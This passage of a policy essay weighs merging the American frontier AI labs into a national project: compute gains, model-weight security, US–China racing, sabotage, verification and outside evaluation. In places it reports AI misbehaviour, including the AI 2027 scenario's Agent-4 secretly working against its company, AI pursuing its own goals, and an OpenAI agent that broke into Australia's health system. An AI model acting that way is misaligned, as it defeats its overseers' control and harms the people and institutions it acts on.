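
### How much compute a merger would add

Suppose a government merges four labs that have equal compute. The project then has four times one lab's compute, which the lab could have reached alone if it had waited long enough. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) how fast the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing. If a lab's compute grew at the same rate, it would take two doublings, or 18 months, to quadruple. More generally, a merger that multiplies compute by k gains

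9 × log₂ k months.

The gain happens once. After that the project grows at the ordinary rate, 18 months ahead of where the lab would have been.

The gain also depends on how much compute serves customers before and after the merger. If each lab already used half its compute for customers and the merged project does the same, pooling quadruples one lab's research compute and gains 18 months. If the labs had no customers before the merger but the project must use half its compute to serve them, research compute only doubles and the gain is nine months.

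Real labs aren't equal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
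| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. At one doubling every nine months, that is a gain of 16 months.

OpenAI has been growing faster than that, though. Its compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, doubling about every six months. At that pace, OpenAI would match the whole pool in 11 months without a merger. It can't outgrow the industry forever, because part of its growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025 it used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the five labs together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. As that share rises, the nine-month figure becomes the better guide.

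| Merger | Research compute compared with OpenAI alone | Gain if compute doubles every nine months | Gain if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.7 times | 7 months | 4.5 months |
| All five labs | 3.5 times | 16 months | 11 months |
| All five labs, with no customers | 7 times | 25 months | 17 months |

The first two rows assume that every lab splits its compute between research and customers in the same proportion. The last row assumes that OpenAI spent half its compute on customers, roughly its share in 2025, and that the merged project spends none. The takeover that Schneier and Sanders propose, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, would gain the least.

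*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, attributes about half of AI progress to more compute and half to better algorithms. If a merger boosted only compute, 16 months of compute growth would be worth about eight months of progress. The true figure could be higher, since researchers with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner.

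The comparison with China is a reason for caution, however. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI alone was therefore using at least about twice as much as they owned in total. Yet Hallard put the American lead at only about seven months in early 2026. Ownership understates the resources of Chinese labs, which can also rent chips abroad and learn from American models. Even so, a very large advantage in chips seems to have produced a fairly small lead.

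### Duplicated runs and lost variety

Ending duplicate training runs would free only a modest share of the labs' compute. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the same were true of four equal labs that each spent half their compute on research, final runs would use less than a quarter of the total, and cancelling three of every four would free less than 19% of the total.

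The labs presumably repeat many of each other's experiments because they keep their results secret. A merged project could share results and skip the repeats. But some repetition is useful, because a second team that can't reproduce a result may have found a mistake.

Separate labs can also try different approaches. If four labs each take their own approach to a hard problem, and each has an independent 30% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). A merged project that chose a single approach would have to raise its chance from 30% to 76% to match that. Four times the compute might be enough if the approach was sound and only needed scale. But if nobody knows which approach is sound, the project may choose the wrong one, and extra chips won't help.

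A merged project could run all four approaches, but one director could cancel three of them after a month of poor results. This matters a lot for alignment, where researchers have no agreed methods. *AI 2027* describes the field as so unsettled that a company can find an expert to call almost any plan safe.

On the other hand, a project can bring in variety from outside. In the scenario's more hopeful ending, the leading company's secure research group has only about ten people with real experience of aligning superhuman systems. The company quickly vets and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which increases its expertise fivefold and reduces groupthink. It does this before any merger, so a lab could get the same benefit by hiring people or giving outsiders access.

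### Consolidation in *AI 2027*

The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By September 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes six to four to slow down.

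A lab that slows down can lose its lead. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts down its Agent-4 model and trains a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. DeepCent, a rival lab that had been two months behind, catches up by December.

In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The shares of world compute change as follows:

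| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other American companies | 50% | 20% |
| DeepCent | 10% | 10% |

The other American companies keep 20% because those chips sit in small clusters, do critical work or would be too hard to secure. OpenBrain's compute grows 2.5-fold, which is worth about 12 months by the formula above. A real merger of the five labs would multiply OpenAI's compute by more, since OpenAI started with a smaller share of the world's chips than OpenBrain.

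Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues present the story as a forecast, which is not evidence that a merger would work, and they say they don't endorse many of the choices in it. It is mainly useful here for showing what a successful merger would require. The heads of the other companies would have to accept token payments in return for not suing and for joining the new project. If they resisted, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". That seems right, because the government's powers under the Act are so uncertain.

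The scenario also has one clear American leader. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario, notes that several companies were close together at the start of 2026 and places two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. Choosing one company to receive the others' chips would be much harder in that world, and the companies that lost out would have better grounds to fight the decision.

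### Whether a longer lead would go to safety

Pooling compute would improve safety only if the project used some of it for safety work. If each of the five labs uses half its compute for research, pooling that half would give the project about 3.1 million H100 equivalents. The project could match OpenAI's earlier research effort with 0.9 million of them and use the other 2.2 million for safety. No single lab could devote that much to safety without falling far behind.

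But those chips could run capability experiments just as well. There might also be too few safety researchers to use them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each frontier company had between zero and a few dozen people working on how to align superhuman systems. Until AI systems can do much of the research themselves, hiring safety researchers might help more than adding chips.

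In *AI 2027*, the extra compute from the merger first makes up for the lead OpenBrain lost after the committee voted for caution, and then helps it race. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Its newest model lists several strategies, including a deal with China that would allow more time, but the president chooses to race. By April OpenBrain has a superintelligent model, and some people beg for more time to make sure it is aligned. They are refused because DeepCent is close behind, and OpenBrain tells the model to keep designing more capable systems.

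Hadshar and Davidson argue that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a country that is far ahead has room to go slowly later. But they also argue that if leaders justify a merger as the way to beat China, it may become politically harder for them to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

The Manhattan Project, which was set up to beat Germany to the bomb, is a discouraging precedent. Many physicists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany wasn't close to having one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left over this on grounds of conscience. The project didn't slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and Los Alamos tested its bomb in July. The war with Japan was still going on, so this is an imperfect test of whether a project slows down once its rival is gone.

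A merged project would probably use a longer lead for safety only if the people who ordered the merger wanted a slower pace from the start and bound themselves to it before they had the chips.

### What would get in the way

The 6.1 million figure adds up chips as if they were interchangeable. As Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, an H100 equivalent measures a chip's peak speed on one kind of arithmetic. It doesn't measure how well different chips work together. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from those two companies. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Engineers would have to rewrite and retune a lot of code before one lab's methods ran well on another lab's machines.

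In *AI 2027* the merged Chinese effort has this trouble. Its mixed chips strain the connections between them, and its training code is slower and fails more often. A stolen American model fixes most of this within about a month. That may be optimistic, but a real project would also have capable coding models. It could also avoid some of the problem by having one data centre train the main model, another produce training data and a third run experiments.

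The cloud companies would need to cooperate as well. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that took over OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to rent most of its chips from companies like these. It could instead steer more cloud capacity to one lab without merging any labs, because so many of the world's chips are outside the frontier labs.

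Cutting off customers gives the largest gain in the table of mergers, but it also costs the most. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, and it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the labs had no customers or investors, Congress would have to provide that much every year for each lab the government absorbed.

The merger would also disrupt research. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic, though nobody can say by how much. If reorganisation halved the speed of research for a year, the project would lose six months of progress, which is most of the eight months that pooled compute might add. After Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the combined group took about eight months to release its first major model, Gemini, so a merger needn't be a disaster. But both teams already worked for the same company and used the same chips, and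 nobody had forced them together in an emergency.

### Fewer places to inspect

After a merger, inspectors would deal with one organisation instead of five. They would have a single set of plans and records to read, and would no longer risk leaking one lab's secrets to another.

The number of data centres would hardly change at first, because the chips would stay where they are. Belfield proposes going further, with an American-led partnership of allied countries and companies that would consolidate frontier training at a few heavily secured facilities. That would make inspection much easier, but only after years of construction.

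Inspectors would also have to watch AI developers outside the five labs. If the labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, some other users might rent enough of the rest to train a dangerous model. A regulator would need the same data-centre audits to catch them whether or not the labs had merged.

### Protecting the model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival state could wipe out years of technological advantage through such a theft. If so, a theft could cancel the whole gain from pooling compute.

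The standard work on the problem is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
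| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached SL3. SL5 is meant to stop attacks that might involve the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would, other things being equal, have better security. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack and perhaps fewer models to steal. The project could also spend more on protection than any one lab, and would probably get the government's best help. To illustrate the effect of having fewer targets, suppose each of five labs has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), so a single project would be safer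 even if its own risk were 30%.

A merged project might well face a higher risk of theft than an ordinary lab, because there would be more to steal. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier ones, before its defences are ready. A successful thief would also get a stronger model than any of the separate labs had. And if the project hired more people and used more buildings than the separate labs combined, attackers would have more ways in.

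They conclude that the overall effect on theft is unclear but probably depends on the thief. A single project would be better at keeping weights from criminals and smaller states, which can't respond to a harder target by spending billions. It would do less to stop China, which has the means and would have a stronger motive.

RAND advises keeping few copies of a model's weights and limiting how many people can access them. Merging labs would help reduce the number of copies, but it would also bring several labs' staff into one organisation, and the experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a significant risk. State control doesn't guarantee good security either. RAND's examples of well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies.

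### When security and pooling conflict

The strictest security would undo part of the benefit of pooling. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written with help from security staff at the labs, requires that the network used to develop and train models have no connection to the outside world. The most powerful models would sit in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each within a single building, and hardware would limit how fast data can leave.

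The speed limit works because weights are large files. A 10-terabyte model would take about three months to leak through a connection capped at 10 megabits a second, which gives defenders time to notice. But training one model across several data centres means constantly moving huge amounts of data between them. Under the draft, staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across sites infeasible. A national project could then own chips all over the country and still be unable to use them together on its most sensitive model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain faces the same choice and keeps its fast connections, with extra monitoring and encryption.

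Research ideas are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new training method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know all of it. A merger is supposed to let researchers from every lab share what they know, but the more they share, the more a single spy could take. Stricter compartmentalisation would reduce that risk but make the project more like the separate labs it replaced.

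### Protecting several labs at once

A government could also protect labs that stay separate. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it could provide strong security or require it, and that companies would have good commercial reasons to comply. If this cut each of the five labs' yearly risk of theft from 10% to 2%, the chance of at least one theft in a year would fall from 41% to just under 10%. A single project with the same help would still be safer, at 2%, unless being a more valuable target made a successful theft about five times as likely.

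The SL5 draft is a sign that this could work, since it is meant to let private labs reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI gave input on it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has published a proposal for a national "sprint" towards the same goal.

Labs may need the state most for vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable spies, and suggest that labs might need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. All of these would draw the labs closer to the government, though they are more like soft nationalisation than a takeover. Hadshar and Davidson admit that they aren't security experts and that protecting several labs may be too hard. Money and skilled people are limited, and five labs would need five sets of guarded buildings.

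Security work has to start early, whoever owns the labs. Secure buildings take years to plan and build, and chipmakers need years to add new protections to their hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to prepare now so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A government that seized the labs in a crisis would have to rely on the security already in place, just when foreign spies had the most reason to attack.

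## How other countries would respond to a national project

Merging the American labs would not end the race between states, and might make it worse. Chinese officials would see the United States gathering its best researchers, chips and models under government control, and would have to guess whether the purpose was to slow AI development or to win the race.

### The case for a national project

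The best-known official call for such a project came in November 2024 from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission. MeriTalk reported that the first of the commission's 32 recommendations to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The program would have given leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The proposal didn't require the government to own or merge the labs.

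Congress hasn't created the programme. The Trump administration adopted the language of a race, calling its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. That November the president launched the Genesis Mission. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in his order, but it gives government scientists AI tools for research and leaves the frontier labs in private hands. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing.

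Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a more ambitious version, which they call a US National Project. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. They think a national project is too dangerous, but discuss it because Washington may well choose it. Put as strongly as possible, the case for one goes like this:

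1. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give the first state to control it an overwhelming military advantage.
2. China could build it too, and nobody can yet verify a promise not to.
3. While the American labs stay separate, they race each other and leak secrets, so the American lead is thin.
4. A merged and well-guarded project would have a longer lead, and could spend part of it on safety at the most dangerous stage.
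5. It could then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted safety rules.

The fourth step is a response to the objection that racing is simply reckless. Aschenbrenner wrote that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" some of it for extra alignment work. If the lead is seven months, as Hallard estimated in early 2026, the project could pause for up to seven months before China drew level. If pooling the compute of all five labs added eight months of progress, the project could pause for up to 15 months.

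Barnett and Scher accept that a single project would find it easier to apply safeguards and to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. They rate it against three alternatives:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
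| States slow each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

According to these ratings, a national project reduces misuse, makes war and lock-in more likely, and leaves the risk of losing control as high as before. The two people who made the ratings favour a halt, and someone who expected alignment to be easy would rate the risk of losing control differently.

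Barnett and Scher also list seven ways the project could fail. China might overtake it, dangerous capabilities might spread, or a war might start. Progress might stall for lack of chips or ideas. The AI might pursue its own goals, or it might not give a decisive advantage, for instance because it couldn't stop a nuclear counterattack. The project's leaders might abuse their power or find no politically acceptable way to use it. If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding all seven (0.9⁷).

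### What a longer lead might provoke

Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, expect that China would change course in response to an American national project, whereas the argument that the project would lengthen the US lead assumes it wouldn't. China might speed up its own work, try harder to steal model weights, or obstruct the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Hadshar and Davidson think racing between the two countries would probably intensify.

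China could cancel the whole gain from pooling American compute by speeding up its own efforts. If mergers in both countries multiplied the leading lab's compute by 3.5, China would need exactly as long to catch up as before. The United States would still have far more chips, but it had that advantage before the merger. Forethought also suggests that China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States.

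In the earlier numerical example, merging the two American labs cut the risk of disaster from 67% to 56%. If the merger provokes the foreign rival, so that the American lead falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the rival's enmity rises from 0.9 to 1, the risk rises to 70%, higher than before the merger. If instead the lead grows to 0.6 and enmity stays at 0.9, the risk falls to 33%.

### Threats to disable the project

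A rival that can't keep up with a national project might try to sabotage it. This is the main objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argues that if the US built superintelligence and lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, and if the US kept control, China would be at its mercy. Either prospect gives China a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

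They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could apply pressure in stages:

- **Espionage:** spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings.
- **Covert sabotage:** corrupting a training run, or making chips fail more often.
- **Open cyberattack:** disabling data centres or the power plants that supply them.
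- **Physical attack:** striking the same targets with weapons.
- **Wider hostilities:** attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues picture the commission's project as a compound in the American desert, filled with chips the government had redirected under the Defense Production Act. Satellites would spot it easily, and many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere throughout construction. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if both sides understood this, neither would attempt a monopoly, and superintelligence would arrive later.

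Physical attack is the least convincing of the proposed responses. As Rendall and colleagues point out, officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Past attacks on nuclear programmes support this argument. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and later joined the United States in bombing Iran's nuclear sites, but none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it. Rendall and colleagues still allow that leaders who could see a rival's AI improving explosively might take the risk, as President Kennedy did in the Cuban missile crisis.

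Covert sabotage is much more plausible because it has a precedent in the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed around a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium, so such sabotage may delay a project without stopping it.

Merging the labs into one project would make sabotage more rewarding. If China ruined a training run at one of five independent labs, the other four would carry on, but the same operation against a single national project could delay all frontier AI development in the US.

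Better security wouldn't necessarily make things safer. Barnett and Scher note that deterrence by sabotage requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for other states to watch the project and interfere with it. SL5, the highest level of AI security, is meant to keep those states out. If a national project achieved this, Beijing would have fewer quiet ways to slow it, and the remaining options would be more violent.

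### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a general argument against racing from two assumptions usually used to argue for it: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They conclude that the American project would face a dilemma, because China can keep pace by copying if it can spy on the project and has a reason to attack if it can't.

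The United States could avoid the dilemma in only three ways, and none of them looks good:

- **China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean.** But then it isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **The project stays secret.** This is unlikely, because other states can observe data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
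- **China thinks it has a good chance of winning.** Then it can afford not to attack, but the race is too close to leave time for safety.

This is a serious problem for the idea of a healthy lead, because a longer lead gives China more reason to intervene. The same assumptions also make developers more likely to lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI could give one country a decisive advantage only if the AI's abilities improved extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise have time to catch up. Control methods are least likely to keep up when progress is that fast.

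The argument works only against people who hold both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, has less reason to fear an attack. A government might also merge its labs purely to slow them down, not to gain superiority, but this would lower the risk of an attack only if China believed it.

Katzke and Futerman think that states could escape the race because it is a trust dilemma. This has the same structure as the easier version of the two-lab example, where each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is. In their scores, two countries that both hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. A country that races alone gets 2, while the one that held back gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but their argument needs them this way.)

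Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever

10p > 1 + p

so p only has to exceed 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could miss a lot and still provide that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on how much a country expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, each country needs to be more than 50% confident that the other won't race. If it is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice even if inspections are perfect. A leader who is sure his own country could control superintelligence will expect a large gain. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

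Even a cautious government could decide to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. The officials consider these outcomes equally bad, so they would go ahead. Restraint would look better to them only if an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10%.

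### How China steers its labs

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is already racing as hard as it can. If it were, a merger of American labs could provoke little further effort. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders don't talk in public as if they meant to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that claims of such a race come almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the threat looking large. Public behaviour can't rule out a secret Chinese project, but one near the frontier would need data centres that are hard to hide.

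The Cairo Review likewise portrays Chinese AI policy as mainly an effort to promote economic growth. Under its "AI Plus" policy, the government wants to spread AI through industry, services, science and public administration. It encourages state-owned companies to invest in compute and work with private developers. It also buys computing services, sets standards and requires evaluations. A 2025 law reaffirms the place of private firms in the economy. The Cairo Review calls the result an "exoskeleton" around the labs, which keep their owners and much of their freedom to experiment.

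It also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the military. In the United States, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Chinese labs' military work may be better hidden, but on the public record American labs are closer to their country's security agencies.

Beijing might take harder measures under any of five conditions:

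- A lab or model becomes indispensable but resists official guidance.
- A serious accident, misuse or political disturbance involves AI.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Labs use foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways the government won't accept.

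The Cairo Review considers the fourth condition perhaps the most important. A successful American national project would come close to meeting it even if nothing changed in China.

If the United States merged its frontier labs, Beijing would probably respond at first by tightening control over Chinese labs rather than seizing them. It could impose stricter licensing, demand access to models, place more Party officials inside companies and decide which labs get compute. These steps would be quicker than a formal takeover and harder for Washington to see, so the United States might not know how strongly its merger had provoked China. A panicked tightening of control could also backfire by driving away the researchers the labs depend on.

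### How each government reads the other

Chinese analysts already treat the American labs as part of a national security project. According to The Cairo Review, they took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override the state's demands. They draw the same conclusion from other evidence, such as a former National Security Agency director's seat on OpenAI's board and President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. When American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, listeners in Beijing may take the comparison as a statement of government intent.

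American analysts make a similar inference about China, and often describe its labs as effectively nationalised. Both sides have some evidence, but each tends to mistake a government's uncertain attempts to manage a new technology for a military plan.

Barnett and Scher count it as an advantage of private development that it alarms China less than an openly military project would. If Beijing already assumes that Washington directs the labs, some of that advantage is gone, and formal nationalisation would be less of a shock. Nationalisation would still remove any doubt about Washington's control, and would give Chinese officials who want a crash programme a much stronger argument.

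### The talks in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to The Standard. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would work on keeping the most powerful models from criminals and other non-state groups, and that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Trade tensions were easing at the time. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States had relaxed some chip controls and China had suspended its export controls on rare earths until November.

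When Xi visited Washington in late September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "Super Intelligence" is only Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese version says "AI Dialogue". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

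The agreed wording does not limit AI development or provide for inspections. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as "short on breakthroughs". It reported that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Before the September meeting, The Cairo Review predicted that the dialogue would be more useful for managing crises than for arms control. Washington fears that cooperation will transfer technology to China, and Beijing fears that safety rules will be used to contain it.

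MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for modest aims in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They recommend that the two countries exchange technical advice on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leave export controls out of the talks. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

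An incident channel would be more valuable if either country had a national project. Training runs sometimes fail for reasons that engineers can't immediately explain. If the only American project failed this way during a crisis, officials might suspect Chinese sabotage, and a quick way to ask Beijing could prevent retaliation.

### Whether two national projects could make a deal

A deal between two state-run projects looks simpler than one among a dozen companies. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, concede that centralising development could make a later halt easier because fewer developers would have to coordinate. The project could even switch to working on the technology for enforcing a halt.

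Most of this benefit would be on the American side, because Beijing can already give its companies instructions. If an American president promised to limit training, no current statute would bind the labs to that promise, whereas a national project could be ordered to stop. But a licensing law would also solve this problem, and arms control has never required governments to own the arms industry. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah, while American inspectors did the same at a state factory in Russia.

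Checking that the other side is complying is harder. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe into why arms control so often fails. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without exposing its other secrets. This is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't closely integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces.

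Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would pass both tests, since it would need unusually large data centres and nothing else would depend on it yet. A nationalised AI industry might fail them, because if the same organisation trained frontier models, ran military software and served civilian customers, an inspector checking the training runs could learn about the rest. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping frontier training off the computers that run military AI, but a national project could do this only by giving up some of the benefits of pooling resources. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a facility complied, though both governments would first have to trust those systems.

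State projects would be easier to stop but probably harder to verify. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so even good inspections might work only for a time.

Governments could start by sharing methods for keeping AI under control, which requires no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet bomb that was stolen or set off by accident would have endangered Americans too. Governments have a similar reason to share AI control methods, since none wants another to lose control of a superintelligent system. Private labs can publish these methods today, but under a national project, officials would have to be willing to declassify them.

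## Secrecy and the loss of outside scrutiny

A national project would also change what people outside it could learn, including the Americans whose government ran it. Whether a lab is transparent depends on who wants to know what, and when. Australia's government did not learn until months later that an OpenAI agent had broken into its health system. The public can learn from a safety report that a model passed its tests, even if the report doesn't give outside researchers enough information to check them. Legislators, courts and other governments each need different information.

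A main reason for pooling the labs is to guard their model weights and methods from spies, and a project built for that purpose would probably be classified in large part. Public ownership alone doesn't make a lab secret. NASA is a government agency, and after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission questioned its managers and engineers in public hearings.

### What outsiders learn now

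Labs publish reports on the risks of their models but leave things out of the public versions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. The numbers are similar, but the public version would have made Anthropic seem more certain than it was. Readers know about the difference because METR read both versions.

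Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind July's Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on how a company monitors the models it uses internally, which outsiders can't see by testing a model. METR had begun to go further with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

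In the autumn, two labs gave evaluators longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff got company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. This was an improvement. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to block the whole review, though it didn't remove anything.

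METR's first large study under this kind of access came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

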